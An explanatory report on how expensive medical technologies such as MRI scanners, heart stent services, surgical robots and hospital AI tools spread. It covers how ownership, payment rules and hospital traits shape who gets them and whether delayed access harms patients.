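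Baker (2010), in *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending*, studied Medicare claims from 1999 to 2005 for 11,844 orthopaedic surgeons, who treat bones and joints, and 5,993 neurologists. During that time, 3,535 of the surgeons and 706 of the neurologists began billing for MRI, which he took as a sign that they had acquired a scanner.

The surgeons who acquired scanners already ordered more scans than their colleagues, but the two groups' trends had been similar, according to HealthExec's report on the study. In the first three months of billing, the gap widened from about 20 extra scans per 1,000 episodes of care to about 45. Overall, MRI use rose by about 38% among orthopaedic surgeons and nearly 20% among neurologists. Spending on doctors and outpatient care rose by $25 per episode (2%) for the surgeons' patients and $91 (6%) for the neurologists'. Some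 of the increase in spending came from procedures other than MRI.

Baker found that much of the increase in scans took place after the day of the first visit, which weakens supporters' argument that office scanners save patients a second trip. The increase was also sudden, so it is unlikely that the surgeons' patients had just become sicker. He attributes the growth mainly to scans that the doctors would not have recommended before they could bill for them.

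Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider (2015), in *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume*, found no such increase. With the support of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, they surveyed practices to learn when each had bought its first scanner. They matched 23 practices that bought one between 2007 and 2009 with 23 that had none, and compared the doctors' Medicare scans in the year before the purchase and the year after. Scans rose from 1.46% to 1.53% of visits at the buying practices and from 0.60% to 0.92% at the others.

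The survey gives more reliable purchase dates than billing records do, but the study is much smaller than Baker's. A 38% increase, the size Baker found, would have added about 0.55 percentage points at the buying practices. By a rough calculation from the published results, the simplest analysis is compatible with an increase of up to about 0.6 points, so it does not rule out an effect that large. The analysis with the most adjustments would rule it out, because it is compatible with an increase of only about 0.2 points. The groups were also poorly matched. About 80% of the doctors in the buying group worked in practices with more than ten providers, compared with 35% in the other group.

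The results may also differ because Medicare paid generously for office scans during Baker's study, and Congress cut those payments before most of the practices in the later study bought their scanners. Both results could be right if owning a scanner leads doctors to order more scans only when each scan pays well. Baker's study is still the stronger evidence because it covers thousands of doctors and shows a change in ordering at the time of purchase.

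Extra scans can lead to extra treatment. Jacqueline Baras Shreibati and Baker studied Medicare patients with low back pain. They used the date a patient's doctor acquired a scanner as a natural experiment, since the purchase would not make the patient's back worse. They linked office scanners to more back surgery, Health Imaging reported. A scan that shows a worn disc gives the surgeon something to operate on, even if the disc was not causing the pain.

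### Certificates of need

A government can also limit the number of machines directly. Some US states do so by requiring a certificate of need for large investments. Congress pushed states to adopt such laws in 1974, when Medicare still refunded hospitals' costs and so gave them little reason to limit spending. Congress dropped the requirement in the 1980s, and many states then repealed their laws. In *Barriers to Entry in the Healthcare Markets*, Stratmann and Baker (2017) counted 21 states that restrict purchases of MRI, CT or PET scanners. This Baker is Matthew Baker, not the Laurence Baker of the managed care and office scanner studies.

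The argument for requiring permits is that a second scanner in a town may mostly take patients from the first, which economists call business stealing. If so, the state can save the cost of the second scanner by refusing it. It is doubtful that the permits work. In an early national study, David Salkever and Thomas Bice (1976) found that certificate-of-need laws, which require such permits, did not reduce hospitals' total investment. Hospitals added fewer beds but spent more on new services and equipment. They responded similarly to the 1983 payment reform, by moving money to whatever the rules did not restrict.

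Vivian Ho, Meei-Hsiang Ku-Goto and James Jollis (2009) studied heart procedures in states that dropped their permit rules. More hospitals then offered bypass surgery, so the average hospital did fewer operations, but the statewide total did not change. This suggests that the permits had prevented duplication without denying patients surgery. Patients were no more likely to die after the rules ended, even though each hospital had less practice, so the benefit of the permits was at most a saving in fixed costs.

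Permit rules can also hurt patients and insurers. A hospital that already has a scanner gains when a rule keeps out a cheaper imaging centre, and it can use the lack of competition to bargain for higher prices from private insurers. Patients and insurers may then pay more, even if the rule saves the cost of a second machine. Patients who live far from the existing scanner are also worse off, as they were in the simulation of caps in Japan. If a law covers hospitals but exempts doctors' offices, new scanners can end up in those offices, where the doctor who orders a scan also earns the fee.

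### What payment rules can and cannot restrain

Payers can influence how many scans doctors order by changing the fee. In 1997, Medicare merged its 210 regions for setting doctors' fees into 89. This raised fees by an average of 1.8% in some counties and lowered them by an average of 1.5% in others, for reasons that had little to do with local patients. Clemens and Gottlieb found that a 2% increase in fees led to about 3% more care. Doctors other than radiologists provided 13% of MRI scans but accounted for most of the increase in MRI, although these estimates are imprecise.

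Their explanation is that a scanner makes a practice more sensitive to the fee. If a practice spends 50 cents of each dollar it earns on staff time and other marginal costs, a 2% higher fee raises its margin by 4%. If the practice buys a scanner, each scan costs it very little, so almost the whole fee is margin. A small fee increase can therefore lead some doctors to buy a scanner, and once they own it they order more scans.

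Rules about ownership are easier to get around, because a law that stopped doctors from owning scanners would not stop hospitals that own them from employing doctors. Gary Young and colleagues studied primary care doctors in Massachusetts who became hospital employees. Healthcare Innovation (2021) reported that the odds of those doctors' patients being referred for an MRI rose by more than 30%.

Doctors also order MRI scans at different rates for reasons that have little to do with profit. In Norway, general practitioners refer patients elsewhere for MRI and do not earn the scan fee. Yet *Variations in general practitioners' referrals to low-value MRI examinations in Norway* (2026) reports that the 10% of doctors with the highest referral rates referred patients for potentially unnecessary scans of the head, lower back and knee three times as often as the 10% with the lowest. Doctors with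 shorter consultations referred more, and those with specialist training in general practice referred less. Lowering the fee paid to the scanner's owner would do little to change whether a hurried doctor orders a scan.

A lower fee also applies to useful and useless scans alike, so the payer has to rely on doctors to give up the least useful ones first. There is some evidence that they do. When Medicare's fees changed, the volume of cataract surgery and other procedures that can wait responded strongly, while the volume of dialysis and cancer treatment hardly responded. Among MRI scans, most of the response was in a group that includes back scans, and little was in head and neck scans.

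## Who gets new technology last, and does waiting harm them?

Rural patients are often the last to have an expensive hospital technology nearby, because hospitals tend to add services in places that already have them. Waiting can be fatal when the technology works and treatment is urgent, as in a heart attack. It does patients little harm when the new technology is no better than what it replaces, and it sometimes protects them.

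### New heart services opened near old ones

Three costly heart services have spread to many US hospitals. In diagnostic angiography, a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart and injects a dye to reveal blocked arteries on X-rays. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), also called angioplasty, the doctor inflates a small balloon inside the blocked artery and often leaves a stent to hold it open. In bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a healthy vessel to carry blood around the blockage.

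In *The Role of Hospital and Market Characteristics in Invasive Cardiac Service Diffusion*, Horwitz, Hsuan and Nichols (2017) followed US hospitals from 1996 to 2014 and estimated each one's chance of adding an invasive cardiac service in a given year. They counted a hospital as offering a service once it billed Medicare for at least 11 procedures a year, and they treated all hospitals within an hour's drive as its competitors. They adjusted for hospital size and teaching status and for the age, income and education of the people nearby.

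A hospital was less likely to add a service if more of the people around it could already get it elsewhere within an hour, as a planner would want. But competitors' decisions had a stronger influence, so new services mostly duplicated existing ones. On average, about 2.1% of hospitals without PCI began to offer it each year, and the rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher when competitors were adding it in the same year. For-profit hospitals were 62% more likely than nonprofit hospitals to add PCI, and government hospitals were 40% less likely.

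A large expansion of cardiac services therefore did little to improve patients' access. *Expansion of invasive cardiac services in the United States* (2013), an earlier study by Horwitz, Nichols and three other researchers, found that 387 hospitals began to offer PCI between 1996 and 2008, but the share of the population with PCI within reach rose by only 5 percentage points. Another 397 hospitals added angiography, and access to it rose by 1 percentage point.

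The same team simulated adding a service at hospitals chosen at random from those that did not yet offer it. More people would have gained access than when hospitals decided for themselves, because random placement does not favour places that already have the service. Suppose a city of 900,000 people has four hospitals, one of them with PCI, and a distant town of 60,000 has one hospital without it. If another city hospital opens a PCI unit, nobody gains access. If one of the four hospitals without PCI is chosen at random, the town has a one in four chance, so on average 15,000 people gain access. Random placement is still a poor policy, since a planner who picked the town's hospital would bring access to all 60,000.

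Access also grew slowly because it was already widespread. By 2000, almost 80% of Americans lived within an hour of a hospital with PCI, according to earlier research that Horwitz and colleagues cite. Some of the others probably live in places with too few patients for a PCI team to maintain its skills.

Some hospitals that added PCI in the same year may have been responding to a stent manufacturer's sales campaign or a local conference rather than copying one another. Horwitz and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that the services would still be duplicated.

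A separate study led by Thomas Concannon supports their conclusion. KFF Health News reported that 251 hospitals added PCI between 2004 and 2008, at a cost of up to $4 billion. According to RAND's *Growth of Cardiac Services Tied to Competition, Not Improving Patient Care* (2013), the new programmes were most likely to open where others already existed, near people who were more likely to have private insurance, and in states with little oversight of hospitals.

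### Rural, poor and minority patients

In California, which abolished certificates of need in the 1980s, communities without a hospital offering percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) nearby were less likely to gain one than communities that already had one. Shen and Hsia (2026), in *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Facility Access and Clinical Outcomes*, examined 590,282 hospital stays for heart attacks there from 2011 to 2022. In 2011, 85% of the patients came from communities within 30 minutes' drive of a PCI hospital, and 79% of these patients lived where at least one more opened nearby during the study. Among patients from communities with no PCI hospital nearby, only 21% lived where one opened.

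Distance was mainly a rural problem. In 2011, 81% of rural patients lived in communities without a PCI hospital nearby, compared with 9% of other patients, as calculated from the study's figures. About 36% of Native American patients lived in such communities, compared with 19% of white patients, 14% of Hispanic patients and 6% of Black patients. Distance therefore does not explain why Black patients in California might get less heart care, since most lived near a PCI hospital.

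Black patients get fewer of these procedures nationally. Pegus, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Health Equity by Normalizing Cardiac Care*, analysed Medicare records from 2012 and 2013 for heart attacks and a related condition in which the heart gets too little blood. Both conditions were about as common in Black patients as in white patients, but Black patients' rate of angioplasty was 46% lower. All these patients had Medicare, so lack of insurance is an unlikely explanation.

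Minority communities can also gain less from reforms meant to speed up care. Many regions now send patients with the most urgent kind of heart attack, in which an artery is usually completely blocked, straight to a hospital with PCI. *Evaluation of STEMI Regionalization on Access, Treatment, and Outcomes* found that patients in minority communities gained less than others, both in reaching such a hospital and in receiving PCI. Deaths within 30 days fell 5.9% among white patients in other communities, but fell little or not at all among white patients in minority communities and among Black and Hispanic patients.

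There is less evidence on income. *Community-Level Procedure Volume and Patient Health Profiles*, a 2026 paper by Shen, Sarkar and Hsia, cites several studies in which new PCI centres opened disproportionately in areas with more resources. Concannon's finding about private insurance is consistent with this, because private insurers usually pay hospitals more than public programmes do.

Surgical robots have spread in a similar way in Germany. *Technology-assisted visceral surgery* (Schmailzl, Fuchtmann and colleagues, 2026) combined hospital reports with census data and driving times to estimate how quickly people could reach each kind of abdominal surgery. About 89% of Germans lived within 20 minutes of a hospital that did abdominal surgery of any kind. The share within 20 minutes of robotic surgery rose from 44.8% in 2020 to 56.8% in 2023. In Berlin, 63.5% of people could reach robotic surgery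 within ten minutes, compared with only 12.6% in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, a thinly populated state on the Baltic coast.

### Scanners per million people

The gaps are wide even among rich countries. Japan has nearly nine times as many MRI scanners per million people as England, according to Mattke and colleagues. In poorer countries, scanner counts can overstate access because some machines sit idle for lack of maintenance.

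Scanner counts do not show how well a country's patients do. A person with a suspected brain tumour loses a great deal if there is no working scanner within reach, but a country with many scanners may use many of them for back pain, where a scan often changes nothing. Chandra and Skinner (2011), in *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care*, found that health spending in the United States grew from 9% to 16% of national income between 1980 and 2008, while the average rise in the other rich countries they compared was 2.7 percentage points. Yet they cite research showing that life expectancy grew more slowly in the United States than in five European countries. Many things besides medicine affect life expectancy, so this comparison cannot show that the extra spending was useless, but it does suggest that a country can spend less on technology than others without having worse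 health.

### Three classes of treatment

Chandra and Skinner explain the mismatch by sorting treatments into three classes. The first works for nearly everyone who is eligible and leaves little room for overuse. It includes antibiotics for bacterial infections. It also includes HIV drugs, which are expensive but go to a clearly defined group of patients. The second class, which includes stents, helps some patients a great deal and many others little or not at all. The third has small or unproven benefits. It includes injecting cement to stabilise bones in the spine, which showed no benefit in randomised trials.

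The difference between the classes lies in how fast the benefit falls as doctors move from the patients who need a treatment most to those who need it less. Chandra and Skinner assume that doctors want to help their patients and keep adding treatment until

*Ψ · s′(x) = λ*

where *x* is the amount of treatment, *s′(x)* is the health gained from a little more of it and *Ψ* is the money value of that health. The threshold *λ* falls when a treatment pays better or when hospitals have more room to provide it. If it changes by a small amount *Δλ*, the amount of treatment changes by about

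*Δx = Δλ / (Ψ · s″(x))*

where *s″(x)*, which is negative, measures how steeply the benefit falls. Suppose the value of a treatment drops by $10,000 with each further patient in a town, and higher fees lower the doctors' threshold by $1,000. They treat 0.1 more patients, or one more in ten such towns. If the value drops by only $100 with each patient, they treat ten more, and all ten gain less than the patients before them.

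Generous payment does little to spread an HIV drug to people who do not need it, but it can greatly increase the number of stents doctors implant. Chandra and Skinner conclude that most health gains come from treatments that work for nearly everyone eligible, while much of the growth in costs comes from treatments of doubtful value.

The same reasoning gives a rough measure of what patients lose when a treatment reaches them late:

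*harm = N · g · b*

Here *N* is the number of eligible patients, *g* is the gap between their treatment rate and the rate elsewhere, and *b* is the average benefit the treatment would bring to those who miss out. A large gap in access does no harm on average if *b* is zero, and it leaves patients better off on average if *b* is negative.

### Beta blockers

Beta blockers, which reduce the heart's workload, cost pennies a dose. By 1985, trials had shown that taking them for about a year after a heart attack could cut deaths by about a quarter. Yet in 2000 and 2001, only 68% of heart attack patients in the typical US state received them.

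In *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care*, Skinner and Staiger (2015) measured the effects of delay. They ranked 2,999 hospitals by how often they used three effective treatments in 1994 and 1995: aspirin, beta blockers and reperfusion (reopening the blocked artery within 12 hours with clot-dissolving drugs or PCI). The fastest fifth of hospitals gave beta blockers to 66% of patients and the slowest fifth to 31%.

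Among 2.8 million older Medicare patients treated between 1986 and 2004, one-year survival was 2.7 percentage points higher at the hospitals that adopted the three treatments fastest than at the slowest, after adjustment for age, sex, race and other illnesses. Hospitals that prescribe the right drugs probably do other things well too, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference. But based on trials of the treatments, we would expect a difference of 3.9 points, so an effect of 2.7 points is plausible.

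For beta blockers alone, the difference in use was 35 percentage points. Skinner and Staiger take the drug to prevent 22% of deaths in a group of patients of whom 33% would otherwise die within a year, a benefit of about 7.3 points. For every 1,000 patients, the formula gives

*1,000 × 0.35 × 0.073 ≈ 25*

extra deaths at the slowest hospitals. This ignores any overlap with the other treatments.

Small differences in speed add up to long delays. In Skinner and Staiger's model, a hospital closes a fixed share *p* of the distance to full use each year, so that after *n* years it gives the treatment to a share

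*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

of its patients. A hospital that began using beta blockers in 1985 and closed 10% of the distance a year would reach 65% by 1995. At 5% a year it would reach 40%. New treatments keep arriving, so a slow hospital never catches up. It stays *(1 − p)/p* years behind the best practice of the day, which is nine years at 10% and 19 years at 5%.

Hospitals that are slow to adopt new technology can speed up, however. Some of the slowest in the mid-1990s were among the fastest to use drug-releasing stents a decade later. Their survival rate rose by 5.5 percentage points in the meantime, compared with 1.5 points at hospitals that went from fastest to slowest.

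Almost any hospital could stock the drug, so neither distance nor price can explain the delay, which Skinner and Staiger attribute to barriers to the spread of knowledge. Major teaching hospitals treated 45% of the patients in the fastest group and only 6% of those in the slowest. The slowest group also had the largest share of patients in for-profit hospitals, 17% compared with 4% in the fastest, although for-profit hospitals were the quickest to add PCI in Horwitz and colleagues' data. A hospital can advertise and earn money from a heart unit, but it gains almost nothing from a drug that costs pennies.

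### Heart stents

PCI can save heart muscle in a patient who has just had a heart attack, but delay reduces the benefit. Shen and Hsia estimated the effect of a new PCI hospital by comparing how results changed in communities where one opened within 30 minutes' drive with how they changed over the same period in communities where none did.

| Change after a PCI hospital opened nearby | None nearby in 2011 | At least one nearby in 2011 |
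|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a PCI hospital | +30.0 points | +1.5 points |
| Received PCI | +5.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Died within 30 days | −1.8 points | no significant change |
| Died within a year | −2.8 points | no significant change |

In communities that previously had no PCI unit, the opening of one was associated with about one fewer death within a year for every 36 patients. The confidence interval for this reduction runs from 1.0 to 4.7 percentage points, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger. A pooled test found a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of community in the effect on deaths within 30 days, but not on deaths within a year. The study was not randomised, and a hospital may open a PCI unit in a town that is improving in other ways.

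Much of the gain seems to come from faster treatment. When a nearby unit opened, the number of patients with the most urgent kind of heart attack who received PCI did not change significantly, but deaths within 30 days in this group fell by 4.8 percentage points. These patients had probably been getting PCI already, but only after a transfer to a distant hospital.

About 70,700 patients lived in communities that had no PCI hospital nearby in 2011 and did not gain one. The same benefit in each of those communities would have meant nearly 2,000 fewer deaths within a year of a heart attack over the 12 years. The true number is probably lower, because some of these places have too few patients to support a good unit. Still, units that opened in communities already within reach of PCI had no detectable effect on deaths.

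In other cases, living near a PCI hospital can leave patients worse off. Many people have stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on predictably with effort. Horwitz and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials that found no evidence that stents, compared with drugs alone, prevented deaths or heart attacks or relieved angina in patients with stable disease. Doctors differ greatly in how readily they use angiography to look for blockages. In 2007, the rate in traditional Medicare was 6.8 per 1,000 people in Honolulu and 39.8 in Gulfport, Mississippi.

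A low rate of PCI can therefore mean that patients went without it in emergencies or that doctors sensibly avoided unnecessary procedures. The 46% difference between Black and white Medicare patients may include some of both, since the white patients' rate is not necessarily the right one. But much of the difference is in heart attack care, where PCI has its clearest benefit, so restraint is unlikely to explain all of it. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to separate emergencies from planned procedures and identify which patients could have benefited.

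### Robotic prostate surgery

Robotic prostate removal was unproven while it was spreading through American hospitals, because no randomised trial had compared it with open surgery. A trial in Brisbane later found that urinary and sexual function two years after surgery were equivalent with either method.

For a man who lived far from a robot in 2008, the benefit *b* was therefore close to zero on the outcomes that mattered most to him, if he had a good open surgeon. It may have been somewhat above zero if the better potency in the São Paulo trial holds up. Distance also matters less for a planned operation than for a heart attack, because a two-hour drive to planned surgery is inconvenient but doesn't endanger the patient's life.

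Men in areas without surgical robots may even have benefited by avoiding unnecessary surgery. Robots led to extra prostate removals in the regions that had them, and some of the extra patients probably had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them.

New evidence can show that a gap in access that seemed harmless is harming patients. In 2020, the earlier of the two years that Schmailzl and colleagues compared, nobody had shown that robots improved abdominal cancer surgery. The REAL trial has since found fewer recurrences after robotic surgery for rectal cancer. If that result holds outside China, rectal cancer patients who cannot reach an experienced robotic surgeon are, on average, modestly worse off. A regional centre could prevent most of that harm without a robot in every hospital.

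### Escaping harm and going unstudied

Late adopters sometimes avoid a treatment that turns out to be harmful. In the LACC trial, women with early cervical cancer were more likely to die after minimally invasive surgery than after open surgery, so patients were safer at hospitals that had not switched. Small pumps that support a failing heart may be a similar case. *An Uneven Playing Field* reports that these pumps have not been linked to better survival, while rates of major bleeding and loss of blood supply to a limb may reach 40% in emergencies. Unequal access to the pumps is much less worrying than unequal access to heart valve repair. The same paper cites evidence that Black and Hispanic patients are far less likely to have valve repair at a busy centre.

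Adopting late does not reliably protect patients, though, because a hospital that is slow to adopt new treatments may also be slow to drop harmful ones. Doctors once gave heart attack patients lidocaine to prevent a dangerous heart rhythm. By the late 1980s, experts agreed that it could increase deaths in uncomplicated cases, yet about 20% of patients still received it in 1994 and 1995. Skinner and Staiger found that the hospitals quickest to use aspirin and beta blockers also tended to be the ones that dropped lidocaine, so they were following the evidence in both cases.

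Patients who get a technology late also tend to be missing from the research on it. Skinner and Staiger left out hospitals that closed or had fewer than five heart attack patients in a year, which reduced their sample from 3.3 million to 2.8 million patients. Horwitz and colleagues dropped several rural hospitals because they could not calculate driving times. Shen and Hsia excluded patients who lived more than 100 miles from the hospital that treated them, assuming most were travelling. Each choice was reasonable, but together they exclude many small and remote places.

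A treatment may work less well where researchers have not tested it. Trials of surgical robots mostly took place in hospitals with experienced surgeons, so a small hospital that buys a robot ten years later has to guess whether the results apply to its own patients. Gains from faster heart attack care were uneven, which shows that a benefit found in one group of patients can be much smaller in another.

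Researchers can also use places that have not yet received a technology as a comparison. Shen and Hsia could estimate the effect of new PCI hospitals only because some communities did not get one and California kept patient records for both groups of communities. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the people who waited lost years of life or avoided an unnecessary operation.

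## How is AI spreading through hospitals, and does its cost change the pattern?

US hospitals have adopted AI much faster than they adopted surgical robots. Some AI tools have also reached small hospitals quickly, because simple tools cost little to start using. But richer hospitals and those in large groups still lead, because connecting AI to patients' records and checking that it works is expensive even for a hospital with few patients.

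Hospitals use two main kinds of AI. Predictive AI estimates a risk or outcome, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Generative AI produces text or other content. Its most common hospital use is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Much of this AI reaches staff through the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records.

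### How many hospitals use AI

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers collected from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. They estimate that 81% of nonfederal US hospitals used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Ambient scribes were used by 73% of hospitals.

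A year earlier the figure for generative AI was 31.5%, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Use seems to have more than doubled since then, but the 2024 survey asked only about generative AI built into the EHR, while the 2025 survey also asked about tools outside it. Use of built-in tools alone rose from 32% to 61%. That is still a very fast rise, and it exceeded hospitals' expectations, as 56% said in 2024 that they had such a tool or expected to have one within a year.

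The new wording may also have changed how hospitals classified their tools. ASTP/ONC, the US government's health technology office, reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their EHR in 2024, while Richwine and colleagues reported 57% for 2025. Hospitals are unlikely to have removed that much software in a year. Part of the drop may come from ASTP/ONC leaving out hospitals that answered "don't know". Some hospitals may also have reported the same tool as separate from the EHR once the survey gave them that choice. If they did this with generative AI too, its use within the EHR grew by more than the figures show.

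Stricter definitions of AI adoption give much lower numbers. In *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026) counted only hospitals that had fully integrated AI into at least one area of their work, and left out pilots.

| Source | Year | What counts as using AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTP/ONC | 2024 | Predictive AI in the EHR | 71% |
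| Richwine and colleagues | 2025 | Predictive AI in the EHR | 57% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | Generative AI in the EHR | 31.5% |
| Richwine and colleagues | 2025 | Generative AI in the EHR | 61% |
| Richwine and colleagues | 2025 | Generative AI, in the EHR or not | 77% |
| Friebel and colleagues | 2024 | Any AI, fully integrated | 34% (nonprofit and government hospitals only) |

*Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* puts 55.7% of 6,173 US hospitals in its lowest tier of clinical AI use. This may overstate how many hospitals use little or no AI in patient care, because the lowest tier probably includes many that did not reply to the survey. The 6,173 hospitals are nearly all those in the country, and only about half usually answer such surveys.

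All these figures count hospitals, not patients or doctors. One person answers for each hospital, and a hospital where five doctors use a scribe counts the same as one where 500 do. Rollins School of Public Health at Emory University used a different kind of data and reported a lower figure for scribes. It found that 62% of 2,784 hospitals using an EHR from Epic, the largest EHR company, had adopted an ambient scribe by 2025.

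The S-curve gives a rough measure of speed. In its simplest version, the ratio of hospitals with a technology to hospitals without it, *F/(1 − F)*, is multiplied by *e^r* every year. For generative AI in the EHR, the ratio rose from 0.46 to 1.56 in one year, so

*r = ln(1.56 / 0.46) ≈ 1.2*

Predictive AI rose from 66% to 71% of hospitals between 2023 and 2024, which gives an *r* of about 0.23. The robot's share of prostate removals in England rose from 5% to 88% in 12 years, which gives about 0.41. A technology takes less than four years to go from 10% to 90% at a rate of 1.2, and nearly 11 years at 0.41. However, the robot figures are shares of operations, while the AI figures are shares of hospitals, and two yearly figures are too few to show that generative AI will follow the curve. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept the AI questions in this year's survey, so a third figure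 should follow.

### Which hospitals lag

Richwine and colleagues estimated how much each hospital characteristic changed the chance of using AI when the others stayed the same. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital group, against independent | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Epic's EHR, against any other | +21.0 | +20.2 |
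| 400 beds or more, against fewer than 100 | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| Top fifth for operating margin, against the rest | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Most deprived fifth of areas, against the rest | −6.0 | −5.5 |
| Critical access hospital, against others | −8.2 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Urban, against rural | −0.2 (not significant) | −1.8 (not significant) |

A critical access hospital is a small, usually remote hospital with a special Medicare payment status. In 2024, 50% of these hospitals had predictive AI in their EHR, compared with 80% of others, according to ASTP/ONC. This 30-point gap is much wider than the 8-point gap in the table. Most of it probably comes from traits common among small, remote hospitals, such as being independent and not using Epic. Adjusting for these traits statistically does not reduce the gap that patients in remote towns face.

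Richwine and colleagues suggest, on thin evidence, that the AI divide may be narrowing. Their evidence is that critical access hospitals lagged on predictive AI but not significantly on generative AI. But the confidence interval for generative AI runs from 7.9 points behind to 1.6 points ahead, so these hospitals may lag almost as much as they do on predictive AI. Most of the associations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI.

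The gap between major teaching and non-teaching hospitals is a better sign that AI is spreading more evenly than surgical robots did. In 2024, 53.9% of major teaching hospitals and 25.9% of non-teaching hospitals had generative AI in their EHR, so the odds of having it were about 3.3 times as high at major teaching hospitals. In the early years of the surgical robot, 45.5% of major teaching hospitals and 8.0% of non-teaching hospitals had bought one, so the odds were 9.6 times as high.

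The same hospitals tend to adopt early each time, though. After adjustment, hospitals that already had machine-learning predictive AI in their EHR were 26 percentage points more likely to be using or planning to use generative AI than hospitals without any predictive AI. In that analysis, which also adjusted for EHR supplier, independent and critical access hospitals no longer lagged, so their disadvantage seems to come mostly from the software and experience they lack.

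For-profit hospitals were the quickest to add heart stent services, but in 2024 only 6.5% of them had generative AI in their EHR, compared with 41.1% of nonprofit hospitals. Another 51.4% of for-profit hospitals planned to add it within a year. By 2025 their use did not differ significantly from that of government hospitals, after adjustment, but those that used AI used it for about four fewer tasks. Friebel and colleagues point out that for-profit hospitals may move quickly when a technology has a clear financial return, which most of these tools did not yet have.

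Friebel and colleagues also looked at hospitals owned by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money, and often a lot of debt, and aim to sell them later at a profit. About a third of these hospitals had fully integrated AI, a share similar to that of nonprofits. After adjustment, the share was 24.5 percentage points higher than at other for-profit hospitals. The comparison uses answers from 70 private equity hospitals and 105 others. Hospitals in one group often make decisions together. When the researchers allowed for that and for differences between regions, the interval for the difference ran from 2.8 points lower to 42.1 points higher.

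Areas with the greatest need do not seem to get AI first. *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* used 2023 data on 3,092 hospitals and found that adoption was clustered geographically and that over 67% of it did not match critical needs, such as shortages of doctors and nurses. *AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers* cites several studies in which hospitals serving the poorest neighbourhoods were less likely to use AI.

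Comparable national figures are harder to find outside the United States. *Prepared Or Unprepared?* (2026) surveyed 761 health workers in Nigeria about their readiness for AI, but it recruited them through convenience and personal contacts, so the results cannot be used to estimate a national adoption rate. In England, the government's ten-year plan for the NHS commits to a national rollout of ambient scribes in all care settings, which would make adoption depend less on each hospital's finances than it does in the American market.

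### How AI differs from a scanner or a robot

Buying AI software differs greatly in some ways from buying a machine. The table compares an MRI scanner and a surgical robot with an ambient scribe and a tool that predicts sepsis.

| | MRI scanner | Surgical robot | Ambient scribe | Sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before first use | £1.89 million, plus building work | About $2 million | Low, usually a subscription | Low if the EHR includes it, high if the hospital builds it |
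| Cost of each use | £46 of staff time | Up to about $1,750 in instruments | Doctor's time to check the note | Staff time to respond to alerts |
| People and data needed | Radiographers and radiologists | Trained surgeons | Doctors who correct notes | Detailed records, and staff who can test the tool |
| Can patients see it? | Yes | Yes, and hospitals advertise it | Often, since it records them | Hardly ever |
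| How it improves | Upgrade or new machine | Upgrade or new machine | Supplier updates the software | Supplier updates the software |
| Suppliers | Several | Mostly Intuitive | A few large firms | Often the EHR developer |

Subscriptions give hospitals less reason to delay a purchase. A hospital that waits a year to buy a scanner can get a newer model at a lower price. Waiting a year for an AI scribe saves the year's fee but brings little other benefit, because the supplier sends improvements to existing customers too. The hospital can also cancel if the tool disappoints. Early adoption is therefore much less risky than buying a robot, which probably explains much of the speed at which these tools have spread. The updates also mean that a hospital may now be using a different version of the software from the one it tested last year.

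Each use also costs more than it seems to. The supplier pays for some computing to produce a scribe's note, but the doctor's time may be the larger expense. In HIT Consultant (2026), family doctor Tim Burdick warns that heavily editing a note can take longer than writing it from scratch.

AI suppliers are less dominant than Intuitive was in surgical robots, but hospitals still depend on a few of them. Rollins School of Public Health reports that three scribes, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, accounted for more than 80% of adoption. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from an independent developer and 61% used their EHR developer's. Hospitals rely on their EHR developer most for tools that have to work inside the record. Among hospitals that used AI to generate messages to patients, 77% used only their EHR developer's tool. Among those that used AI to help read medical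 images, 73% used only tools they bought elsewhere or built themselves. Richwine and colleagues note concerns that EHR companies may restrict other firms' AI, which would give EHR companies some of the power over hospitals that Intuitive had.

### Why small hospitals get the simple tools first

An AI scribe's price usually depends on how many doctors use it. If a subscription costs $3,000 a year per doctor and each doctor has 3,000 patient visits, the scribe costs $1 per visit, whether the hospital has five doctors or 500. Like Intuitive's usage-based leases, per-doctor pricing turns a fixed cost into a marginal one, so a small hospital is at little disadvantage. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a family doctor who uses Microsoft's Dragon Copilot at the 25-bed Artesia General Hospital in rural New Mexico. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 ways rural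 hospitals are using AI to boost access* reports that many rural hospitals choose such targeted tools over large technology projects.

Larger AI projects are much more like buying a surgical robot. Friebel and colleagues cite estimates that putting AI into a hospital often costs $2.5–5 million up front and takes 18 to 24 months to produce a positive return. Even the lower figure is more than the price of a typical da Vinci robot. The money pays for connecting software to the hospital's records, training staff and checking the results, and much of that work is the same for 1,000 patients as for 100,000.

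As with a scanner, the cost per patient depends on how many patients share the fixed cost. A $2.5 million project that lasts five years costs $500,000 a year. An independent hospital with 1,000 admissions a year pays $500 per admission. A group of 20 hospitals with 10,000 admissions each pays $2.50. If each hospital also had to spend $100,000 a year, the group would pay $12.50 per admission and the independent hospital would pay $600.

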